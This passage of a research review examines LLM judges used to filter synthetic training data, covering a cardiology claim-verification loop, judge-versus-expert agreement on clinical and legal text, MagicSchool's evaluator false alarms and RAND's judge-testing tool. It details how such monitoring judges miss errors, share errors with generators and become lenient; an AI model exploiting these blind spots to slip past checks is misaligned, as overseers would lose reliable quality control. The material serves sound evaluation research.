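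|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one set-up | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

The 100% is true by definition, because the audit covered only flagged claims. This also makes every recall figure here too high, because the 59 don't include hallucinations that no run flagged.

The right number of votes depends on what happens to a flagged claim. If the developer discards the item, a false alarm removes only one good item, so a single flag may be enough. If a rewriter revises the claim, it can turn a correct claim into a wrong one after a false alarm, so it seems safer to wait until several checks agree.

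Vladika and colleagues also tried combining repeated verdicts from the same model, but found no significant gain and slightly lower recall. Recall can't fall if a single flag is enough, so they must have used some kind of vote.

The second check may work better if a different model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model, GPT-5.4, found 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model.

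Repeated checks should also be separate from each other. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, a reviewer that checked the same text in successive rounds found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.263 to 0.303, compared with 0.376 for a single review.

### How a wrong flag spoils a correct claim

Masimov and colleagues count a loop as converged when the verifier no longer refutes any claim in the answer. Between 85.2% and 95.1% of loops converged. These percentages seem to cover only the quarter or so of answers that were initially flagged, since that would fit the paper's report that 96.2% to 98.8% of all final answers had no flag.

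Convergence doesn't mean that the answer is correct. The rewriter may have fixed the error, or it may have made the claim so vague that the verifier stopped objecting. The verifier may also have accepted a claim that is still wrong. The audit followed each distinct claim to the end:

| Outcome | Hallucinations | Wrongly flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
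| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The loop fixed 64% of the hallucinations and introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims it had wrongly flagged. It made about two correct claims wrong for every five hallucinations it fixed.

For example, suppose an answer correctly says that the guideline recommends a drug for patients with heart failure, but the search returns a passage about patients without heart failure, for whom the drug only "should be considered". The verifier flags the claim as contradicted by the passage. GPT-5.4 then receives the claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, with instructions to fix that problem and keep everything else.

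The paper doesn't mention giving GPT-5.4 the passage, so the model may be unable to detect that the passage is about other patients. If it weakens the recommendation as instructed, the claim becomes wrong. On the next check the search will probably find the same passage, and the verifier will accept the claim, so the loop will end with the error in place.

The search results fit this explanation. The section-limited search should return fewer passages about the wrong patients, and 95.1% of its loops converged, compared with 85.2% to 89.5% for the other set-ups. Developers of training data can go further by giving both the verifier and the rewriter the exact passage the item came from. This made little difference for the short dialogue replies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, but neighboring recommendations in a guideline are easier to confuse.

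The damage from wrong flags also depends on whether the rewriter acts on them. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had models review solutions to 100 olympiad math problems, 52 of which were correct. When the model that wrote the solutions reviewed them, it rejected 18 of the correct ones. It changed its answer in only three of those cases, each time to a wrong one, and the other 15 stayed correct because it did not act on its criticism.

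A low rate of damage therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 left 12 of the 75 wrongly flagged claims unchanged, and a rewriter that followed instructions more closely might have spoiled more of them. A more precise reviewer avoids this problem. In Tanveer's experiment, a model from another family rejected only one of the 52 correct solutions and raised accuracy from 52% to 64%.

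Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect of revising everything:

change in accuracy = share wrong × recovery rate − share correct × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it spoils. In one of Zhang's tests, Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions without any new evidence. It fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones, but accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. About 89% of the answers were correct at the start, so the small harm rate applied to far more answers than the recovery rate did. A loop should therefore rewrite only flagged claims.

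Correction harm also occurs in other specialist fields. Medical experts rated the answers of Vladika and colleagues and found that the loop improved 7.7% to 50% of them, depending on the question set, and made up to 8% worse. On real cases from a hospital's tumor board, the rewriter falsified 17% of the correct facts that the verifier had wrongly flagged, close to the 20% in cardiology. It falsified none on the other three sets, but false alarms were rare there.

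*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 14.3% and 46.4% of corrected answers scored worse than before. Those scores came from automatic measures that matched human ratings poorly, so the range is only a rough sign of harm. The pipeline sensibly doesn't rewrite claims that leave out a condition or exception in the law, because a rewrite without a passage that directly supports it might replace one distortion with another.

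### The tenfold reduction

After the last rewrite, the 1,920 final answers still contained 76 flagged claims. The audit found that 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. Of the 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, 17 (35%) came from rewriting, 3 followed another guideline version, and 3 were new errors of other kinds.

The tenfold figure compares the 284 hallucinated claims in the first answers with the 32 final answers that contained at least one of the 49 errors. Those 32 answers are 1.7% of the total, which is the paper's headline result. The tenfold figure therefore compares a number of claims with a number of answers. If we count claims in both sets of answers, the reduction is about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

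The more serious problem is that both numbers include only claims that the verifier flagged. To estimate what it missed, the internist read 100 claims that it had marked as supported, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five errors. The sample deliberately included every claim that a second judge disputed out of a larger random sample of 300. Of the 11 disputed claims, 3 were wrong, and of 89 others, 2 were wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives:

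error rate = (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 errors, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. The table adds them to both sides of the comparison. It assumes that the accepted claims come from the first answers, as the sample did, and that the missed errors stayed in the text:

| Missed errors | Wrong claims before | Wrong claims after | Reduction |
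|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

Even the most favorable estimate of missed errors gives a reduction of less than threefold. The central estimate also implies that the verifier caught only 284 of 736 wrong claims, or 39%. And 452 errors in 1,920 answers is nearly one for every four answers, so up to 24% of the final answers may contain an error that the 1.7% leaves out. (The share is lower if several errors fall in the same answer.)

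These estimates are rough because they depend on five errors and on one clinician, who is also an author of the paper. The sample didn't include claims marked as unverifiable, which also pass the gate and could be wrong more often.

For training data, the errors the verifier missed matter more than the 49 it flagged. A training pipeline would normally discard any item that still has a flag after the last rewrite, which would remove all 49 errors along with the 27 correct claims. Errors that the verifier accepts, including any the rewriter introduced, would get into the training set. The 17 errors from rewriting don't include any of these, because all 17 were still flagged.

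The five missed errors all slightly altered the guideline's content rather than inventing it. One answer gave a recommendation the top grade when the guideline gives it the second-highest. Another excluded 130 from the target range for systolic blood pressure, although the guideline includes it. Two answers put the cutoff for a certain kind of fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A model is most likely to learn repeated errors like this from its training data.

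### Using a second judge to direct human review

The second judge, GPT-5.4, used the same prompt and passages as the verifier. It rechecked all 606 flagged claims and the random sample of 300 supported ones. The two models agreed on 74.2% of these claims, which is well above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.505).

The second judge could make rewriting safer. It agreed with the verifier on 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but on only 113 of the 235 verifier errors. If the loop rewrote a claim only when both models refuted it, precision would rise from 47% to 61%, and the loop would still rewrite 82% of the hallucinations it now flags. The second judge also wouldn't have flagged 20 of the 44 claims that ended in correction harm.

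Among accepted claims, disagreement between the two models is a good guide to where the errors are. The internist found that 27.3% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the rest. Scaled up to all accepted claims:

| Accepted claims | Number | Wrong | Claims to read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge disputes | 523 | 143 | 4 |
| Second judge doesn't dispute | 13,751 | 309 | 45 |

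A clinician who read only the 523 disputed claims would find about a third of the missed errors while reading less than 4% of the text. At the study's prices, getting the second judge's verdict on every accepted claim would cost about $100. But the 27.3% error rate comes from only 11 claims, and its 95% interval runs from 9.7% to 56.6%, so the clinician might have to read between 2 and 10 claims to find each error.

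*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, provides separate evidence for the approach. When two judge models disagreed about whether an answer was correct, human raters also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges therefore helps identify items that are hard for people too, and one reviewer may not be enough to settle them.

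Agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim is correct. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation]

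The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. Errors of leading models and small open-weight models were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.07. A small, less accurate model might add more as a second judge than another leading model, though it would also raise more false disputes for people to read. Both correlations were measured on judges choosing between two responses, so they may not hold for judges that check claims against a source.

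GPT-5.4 was an awkward choice of second judge in the cardiology study because it had also written the answers. If it recalls a cutoff incorrectly, it may write the wrong number and later fail to flag it, although access to the passage should help.

About two-thirds of the missed errors are in claims that neither model disputed, so reviewers should also read a random sample of those claims. If 2.2% of them are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 11 errors, and reviewers could estimate that the true rate is between roughly 1% and 4%.

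## Judges compared with experts on clinical and legal text

The cardiology audit revealed the verifier's missed errors only because a clinician read claims the verifier had accepted. Other researchers have compared judges with experts on clinical text, with results ranging from close agreement to almost none. Much of the spread comes from what they asked the judge to check, which statistic they used, and whether they counted an inference as a hallucination. An agreement figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will perform in another pipeline.

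### Two pipelines for synthetic clinical notes

Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, built a training set for identifying from clinical notes whether a patient is on parole or probation. Real notes are private, so they had GPT-4o mini write 10,014 excerpts, nearly all single sentences of about 15 words. The model also labeled each excerpt with the legal status, whether the text affirms or denies it, and whether it is current, past or future.

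Removing near-duplicates left 8,266 excerpts. The judge, GPT-4.1, then labeled the same excerpts independently. The pipeline discarded 687 of them (8%), mainly because the two models disagreed about the status or about whether the text affirmed it, and kept the other 7,579. If the models disagreed only about the period, the pipeline kept the excerpt and used the judge's answer.

So the judge checked the excerpts' labels rather than their facts, since the excerpts have no source to be faithful to. For example, a sentence about a man who finished probation in 2019 is useful as long as its label is "past".

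Two experts reviewed 1,517 of the accepted excerpts, and their labels matched the pipeline's on 90.05%. This implies that about 10% of the accepted excerpts, or some 750 in the full set, are still mislabeled. Even if all 687 discarded excerpts were mislabeled, discarding them removed fewer than half of the roughly 1,440 faulty ones, not counting the periods that the judge corrected. But the experts agreed with each other on only 91%, so some of the remaining faults are probably matters of opinion.

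Mitra and colleagues tested the models on synthetic excerpts and on 293 real notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the synthetic set, had an F1 score of 0.96 on the synthetic excerpts and 0.81 on the real notes, where a keyword search that allowed for negation scored 0.78. Clinical RoBERTa, a much smaller model, also scored 0.96 on the synthetic excerpts but only 0.30 on the real notes. A developer who tested only on held-out synthetic text would have thought the two models equally good. The researchers didn't train a model on the unfiltered excerpts, so it is unknown how much the judge improved the results.

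*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes an NHS England pipeline that creates a fictional patient, then uses GPT-4o to write a timeline of the hospital stay and a note for each event. The released set covers 70 patients, with roughly 20 to 50 notes each.

Two model validators can both judge and rewrite text. One reads the timeline and rewrites unrealistic parts. The other compares each note with its event and the patient's details, and changes the note if something important is missing or altered. Both steps can run several times.

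The note validator allows added details if they are realistic and consistent with the event. If the event mentions a fever after surgery, the note may add a temperature of 38.4°C, but it must still mention the fever. Most of the gates in earlier sections instead catch additions and miss omissions. Allowing additions makes sense for a fictional patient, who has no real temperature to misreport. But if a developer trained a note-writing model on pairs of these events and notes, the model would learn to make up temperatures.

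Poulett and colleagues don't report how many notes the validators changed or how often clinicians agreed with them. They also built separate judges to score the notes for fluency, groundedness and relevance, but don't report the scores. Clinicians commented on several rounds of drafts during development, though none reviewed the released set. Their comments led to fixes for, among other problems, notes that described sepsis with no identified cause and notes that didn't record that the doctor had ruled out warning signs.

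The team also noticed that GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. A judge that reads one record at a time would pass all these records, because the allergy is plausible in any single patient. The pipeline now draws allergies at random according to how common they are nationally.

### Judges that agreed with clinicians

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best results for a clinical judge. Seven physicians scored summaries of real patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, and the judges used the same rubric and records. On 40 test summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. This statistic compares how much scores vary between items with how much raters differ on the same item, and 1 means perfect agreement.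 The judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, compared with 10 minutes and about $50 for a physician.

The figure overstates how well the judge would work as a filter. Croxford and colleagues used a version of the statistic that ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored everything one point too high could still get a perfect 1. The judge, o3-mini, typically matched the physicians' score or exceeded it by a point, so a fixed threshold could accept text that the physicians would have scored below it.

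Their version also gives the reliability of an average over raters, which is higher than that of a single rater. With two raters, here the median physician score and the median of seven judge runs, the conversion is:

single-rater figure = 0.818 ÷ (2 − 0.818) = 0.69

That is close to the 0.677 they report for Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement. The coefficient also pools all nine qualities, and only accuracy deals directly with hallucination. A judge could agree closely with physicians on organization and clarity while missing invented diagnoses.

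The choice of model made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.332 with the same rubric, and 0.560 after training on the physicians' scores. A panel of o3-mini judges that discussed each summary did worse (0.768) than a single o3-mini judge. In one case, the panel's agent meant to score high and its agent meant to score low both gave the summary's organization a 5, which the panel adopted. The single judge flagged a statement that was out of order and gave a 3, as the physicians had.

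There is also good evidence that judges can check single claims. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in healthcare, describes VeriFact, which checks each statement in a hospital summary against the patient's record. VeriFact matched the clinicians' reference verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. The clinicians agreed with each other on 66.6% to 88.5% of statements, depending on who wrote the text and how the researchers split it into statements.

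The result suggests that a judge with access to the record can do this job well. It doesn't show that the system beats clinicians, because a verdict settled from three opinions is a more consistent target than one colleague's opinion. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling the 13,290 statements.

### Judges that didn't

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compares judge models with radiologists on detecting hallucinations. Six models each summarized the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists, producing 180 summaries. Groups of three radiologists agreed on whether each summary contained information that wasn't in the record, and six judge models with 20 to 33 billion parameters answered the same question. Kendall's coefficient of concordance (W) between judge and radiologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.55.

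W runs from 0 to 1, but its midpoint doesn't mean moderate agreement. For two sets of ratings, here a judge's and the radiologists', it relates to the ordinary rank correlation like this:

rank correlation = 2W − 1

A W of 0.5 therefore means no correlation, and the range of 0.37 to 0.55 corresponds to correlations of −0.26 to 0.10. By this reading, none of the judges did noticeably better than chance.

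But the formula assumes a correction for ties, and yes-or-no ratings consist almost entirely of ties. Borisov and colleagues don't mention a correction. Suppose they made none, and a judge and the radiologists each answered "yes" for 72% of the summaries, which was the radiologists' average. W would then be about 0.30 by chance and only 0.61 with perfect agreement, so 0.55 would be an excellent result. Borisov and colleagues regard the consistency as low, and a table of how often each judge and the radiologists said yes and no would have settled whether it is. The published range shouldn't be compared with Croxford and colleagues' 0.818 as if both were on the same scale.

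Two of the judge's mistakes were plain reading errors. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in the record, and the judge failed to flag it. Another summary correctly reported a chest X-ray from April 4, 2025, but the judge marked the X-ray as absent from the record. Searching the record for the date would have prevented the second error.

In the same study, one judge rated the completeness of a single summary as 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, though it listed the same shortcomings each time. A developer who switches from a 5-point to a 10-point scale therefore can't just double the threshold.

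*Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments* (Yan, Chotkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on synthetic speech. In one common test for dementia, patients describe a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy steals cookies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions like those that patients with and without dementia might give. Two people and a judge rated 30 of these for qualities such as accuracy and coherence. The judge's ratings correlated with the two people's ratings at 0.448 and 0.392, while the two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.66.

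Yan and colleagues call this comparable to human agreement. That claim is weakly supported, but 30 items are too few to rule it out, since the 95% interval for 0.448 runs from about 0.10 to 0.70. The judge was also much more lenient than the two human raters, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with their 2.4 and 2.8. A threshold of 3 would therefore probably accept many responses that people considered only fair.

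The prompt instructs the judge to look for objects that a typical test picture wouldn't show, but includes only the question and the response, not the drawing or a list of its contents. The judge therefore had to guess whether an object was in the drawing. GPT-4o's descriptions, for example, mentioned a swing and a man with a lawnmower, and the drawing contains neither.

The synthetic speech also made poor training data. A classifier trained on real descriptions scored 0.78 at telling the diagnostic groups apart in other real descriptions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained on GPT-4o's best descriptions, it scored 0.57 on real ones but 0.88 on synthetic ones.

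### Does an inference count as a hallucination?

Doctors write many things in a patient's notes that nobody said during the consultation. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Augnito, measured how much this affects a judge. A language model wrote notes from 100 consultation transcripts. A judge with strict instructions flagged any claim the transcript didn't state explicitly. A second judge also accepted medical synonyms and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

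| Who checked the notes | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Strict judge | 35.2% |
| Judge that allows inference | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

In one transcript, a patient with burning stomach pain had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The strict judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". It flagged "lisinopril" because he had used the brand name Zestril. It also flagged the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor never named it, although he ordered a test for the bacteria that cause ulcers.

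Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the strict rate mostly reflects the design of the check. They are right about synonyms, since a training pipeline that rejected terms like "emesis" would throw away good data. But the close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is weaker support than it seems, because two raters can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims, and the study reports no claim-by-claim agreement. The second judge also got entries from medical dictionaries and drug lists and had to look for support in every section of the note's facts, so the new rubric may deserve only part of the credit.

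The second judge also accepted claims that are hard to call inferences. It passed "alert, in no acute distress", a finding not in the transcript, and "consider GI referral if symptoms persist", a plan the doctor never mentioned. Unlike an inferred diagnosis, which is an opinion about facts in the transcript, these claims report what the doctor saw and decided. A model trained on such notes would learn to add the usual findings and plans for a condition, whether or not the doctor made them.

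The note for this patient contains a subtler example, which looks like a harmless translation into medical shorthand. It gives him a smoking history of 15 pack-years, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he averaged a pack a day. The second judge had to flag unsupported drugs, doses, diagnoses and tests, but it isn't clear that any of those rules covers smoking history.

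If the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the developer has to decide in the prompt which inferences to accept. It would be better for the judge to mark each claim as stated, inferred or unsupported, so that the developer can decide afterwards which inferred claims to keep. For a model that will write patients' notes, it seems reasonable to keep inferred diagnoses and reject inferred findings and plans. For a model that only has to recognize diseases in text, it may be fine to keep all of these.

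### The same judges in three formats

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared judging formats on German texts from a university hospital. Six open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters scored summaries on a scale, chose the better of two discharge summaries, and marked sections of patient letters as containing an error or not. Each model worked with several prompts. For each format, the authors then took one of the judges that agreed best with the experts and worked out what would change if it replaced them:

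| Format | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | 57.2% of scores changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Better of two texts | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Error or no error | 10% of major and critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges can't safely replace experts, and the last row alone justifies that conclusion for letters that go to patients. The 57.2% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because it measures the judge against the median of several experts, and any single expert would often differ from that median too. Most judges were about as far from the median as individual experts were on summaries of nursing notes, but clearly further away on summaries of medical reports.

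The error-detection results are the most important ones for a gate. Recall ranged from 0.13 to 0.90, depending on the model and prompt. The judge with the highest recall also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, because it raised so many false alarms. Those might make it too annoying for a hospital to use, but a developer who can easily generate replacements should prefer it.

On the medical reports, the judge used for scoring also overrated accuracy and underrated thoroughness. The share of summaries whose accuracy it scored higher than the experts did was 64 percentage points larger than the share it scored lower, and its accuracy scores were on average 0.66 points too high on a 5-point scale. A developer who used these scores to choose training data would let through inaccurate summaries and reject some that were complete enough.

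Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges differ from experts most when the experts all agree, but this may result largely from their measure. It compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts' scores, so any deviation counts for more when the experts are unanimous, as they acknowledge. The judges' average distance from the experts' median was slightly smaller on items where the experts agreed more.

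*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies published up to February 2026. Agreement between judges and people was often moderate to strong where it was measured, but it varied a lot between tasks. This fits the studies above. The evidence is very recent, with only 7 of the studies from 2024. Two-thirds of the 134 used OpenAI models as judges, and their results may not carry over to the smaller models that hospitals run on their own machines to protect patient data.

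### Questions about statutes

Experts have been harsher on generated legal text. For a set of questions about statutes from May 2026, they accepted 312 of 697 generated question-answer pairs (45%). Some of the rejected pairs contained legal errors, and others concerned editorial changes to a statute, which the prompt for classifying changes should have excluded.

A faithfulness judge could catch some of the legal errors, but a pair about an editorial change could still pass. If a revision replaces "chairman" with "chairperson", an answer about the new wording can match the statute exactly and still teach a model nothing about the law. The developer has to check for relevance separately, preferably before generating the pair.

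Even a decent judge would leave many faulty pairs in the data because so many of the drafts are bad. The experts rejected 385 pairs and accepted 312, so the odds of a fault were 1.23. The verifier in the RAGTruth study cut the odds of a fault by a factor of about five at a threshold of 0.50. If a judge did as well here, the odds would fall to 0.24, meaning about 19% of the pairs it kept would still be faulty. Improving the classification prompt would probably help more than a stricter threshold.

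### Why judges err in specialist fields

Sometimes the judge lacks the necessary medical knowledge. One of the judges in Borisov and colleagues' study flagged the term "non-small cell lung cancer" in a summary because the record listed the diagnosis as a malignant tumor of the lung. The record also specified squamous cell carcinoma, a type of non-small cell lung cancer, so the summary contained no error. Giving the judge a list of medical terms can fix this, but only 6 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed gave the judge any retrieved reference material.

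Judges with specialist training are a less reliable fix. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, the medical model MedGemma had the lowest recall for errors, at 0.13 with one of the prompts. A version of Qwen with extra training in Russian agreed with the radiologists better than the original did on most general qualities, but no better on hallucinations.

A separate problem arises when the judge or the generator relies on information that used to be true. The cardiology audit found some outdated claims. Statutes change too, and a model's training data may contain the old text far more often than the new one. The remedy is to store the dated source with each item and give that version to both the generator and the judge.

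A longer prompt doesn't always resolve disagreement about what counts as an error. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, detailed rules for each quality made the scores of all six models less accurate, while worked examples helped most of them. Borisov and colleagues also found that describing every point on the scale never gave the best overall agreement. But Genovese and colleagues describe a judge of medical answers whose average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 to 0.94 points with examples and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines. Developers should therefore test a new rubric on labeled items before assuming that more detail is better.

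Judges also miss some of the same flaws as the generators they check. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary to the model's in 85% of Pakull and colleagues' comparisons, while the judge chose it in only 66%. All six judges leaned toward the model's text when the order of the two summaries changed. Several leaned further than the model that had written the summaries, so a model recognizing its own work can't be the only cause. Pakull and colleagues suspect that judges favor the surface style that language models share.

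This limits how much a developer gains by choosing a judge from another company. It also fits Croxford and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o gave its own summaries lower scores than Mixtral did, because a judge can give its own text low scores and still miss the same errors as the generator.

Experts may disagree about what makes a good text. A radiologist who treats many cancer patients expects a summary to list the number of therapy cycles, while one who reads preventive scans considers that clutter. No judge can match both, and averaging their scores produces a standard that neither would use. Genovese and colleagues cite a study in which three experts rated answers to patients' questions, and all three agreed on only 66% of the ratings. A developer loses little by leaving disputed items out of the training set, but should keep them when testing the judge, since dropping them would make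 it look more accurate than it is.

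## Reducing a judge's false alarms: MagicSchool's evaluators

False alarms matter more when a person has to read every flag than when the developer only has to generate another item. MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools serve millions of teachers, used 21 judges to monitor its products, and almost everything they flagged was fine. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes three changes that cut the false alarms by 99%, while the judges still caught every case in a test set of severe failures.

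Most of these judges check student safety, tone, teaching value or response structure rather than faithfulness, but two come closer, one checking for false facts and the other for ungrounded claims. Developers of training data can learn from MagicSchool how a judge behaves when real faults are rare, as they are with a good generator. But the changes made the judges more lenient, and a gate for training data usually needs to be stricter.

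### Why most flags are wrong when faults are rare

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is faulty. A judge with full recall catches it, but also wrongly flags 2% of the 999 sound items, which is about 20. Only 1 flag in 21 is right, although the judge is right about 98% of the items. With *h* for the share of faulty items, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = h × r ÷ [h × r + (1 − h) × f]

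Recall is already perfect in this example, so only a lower false-alarm rate can increase the share of flags that are right. If that rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, about half of the flags would be right.

A filter with a 2% false-alarm rate discards only 2% of the sound items, so low precision alone is a poor reason to loosen it.

MagicSchool's judges failed 140,000 responses in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second judge model disagreed with 94% of those failures. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the share of responses that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before concluding that only the measurement had changed. In a training pipeline, the same upgrade would have caused most of the examples to be rejected.

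### Three changes

The first change was to run the same judge with the same rubric up to five times and flag a response only if every run fails it. The runs stop as soon as one passes the response, so most responses still need only one call. Responses with split verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list.

The team also chose a model for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgments of tone, writing and teaching, while GPT-5.4 handles most checks of mathematics and structure.

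Finally, they softened the rubrics. Ten judges now fail a response only if the fault is unambiguous, and six only if it dominates the response. Eleven assess the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist. For example, the old rubric for sycophancy failed a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also gave specific corrections. The new one fails it only for five or more, and only if the praise is also obviously excessive and crowds out the teaching.

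Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but the rubrics appear from their records to have helped most. Going from one run to three with the same rubric cut three judges' flags by only about 40% on average. If the runs' errors had been independent, a 2% false-alarm rate would have fallen to 0.0008%. A judge that wrongly flags a response evidently tends to do so again, so repetition can't remove most of its mistakes.

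### What the two test sets measured

The team used two synthetic test sets. The first had 2,482 requests designed to provoke failures, each with an ordinary answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These answers had no labels, so the set mainly showed how often the judges flagged one. The second had 570 responses with deliberately severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and people had confirmed every one.

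| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Answers with no flag from any judge | 396 (16%) | 2,410 (97%) |
| Severe failures caught, range across judges | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The fourth row shows how the old judges would have worked as a filter. A developer who kept only the answers that all 21 judges passed would have kept just 16% of them, and almost all of the rejections would have been mistakes.

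The fall in false alarms is too large to doubt, but the rise in real failures from 24 to 43 is less certain. Of the 43, 30 were malformed or cut-off answers. The judge for cut-off answers raised 13 flags before the changes and 14 afterward, while the judge for malformed answers raised 49 before and 16 afterward. If the old flags covered the same faulty answers, at least 29 of them were correct, which is more than the 24 real failures found in the first audit. That audit relied partly on fixed rules, so it may have counted some real failures as false alarms. Even if the old flags had included all 43 failures, though, precision would have been only about 1%.

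The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 answers it used to measure them. New answers would probably produce more false alarms.

### Severe failures and subtle errors

A judge that catches every severe failure may still miss subtle factual errors. In one of the severe cases, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the response comments only on the writing. A judge that screens training data has to catch smaller errors, such as the heart-rate cutoff of 175 instead of 170 that the verifier missed in the cardiology study.

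The team made this worse by dropping borderline cases and any case on which people and judge models disagreed. That left out many of the errors a judge is likely to miss. The set also has only 12 severe cases, so even if a judge catches all of them, the 95% interval for its true catch rate extends down to 73.5%.

After the changes, the judge for false facts flagged 1 of the 2,482 answers instead of 48, and the judge for ungrounded claims flagged none instead of 103. Most of the flags that disappeared were probably false alarms. But both judges now weigh the response as a whole, so one wrong date in a good lesson plan may pass. MagicSchool can reasonably accept such misses in a system meant to find problems worth a product change, but a developer of training data usually can't.

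A better test set for a faithfulness gate would contain small errors, such as a changed number, a missing condition or "is recommended" in place of "should be considered". Each faulty item also needs a correct version for comparison, as in Mohammadi's test.

### Testing a judge with altered copies

The research organization RAND has released a free tool that automates part of this work. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, have a model alter existing items in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict:

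- It rewrites a response so that the correct verdict flips.
- It changes only the layout, such as blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
- It paraphrases the response.
- It makes the response longer or shorter without changing the content.
- It repeats the response exactly, to see whether the judge is consistent.
- It writes new responses for each point on a rating scale.

For AI agents, the tool edits records of their actions to add or remove violations. A person can accept, correct or reject each altered item before it goes to the judge.

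Dev and colleagues tried four judges on two sets of harmful requests (FORTRESS and HarmBench), student essays scored from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE), and records of agents given harmful tasks (AgentHarm). These are the average shares of expected verdicts:

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
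| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |

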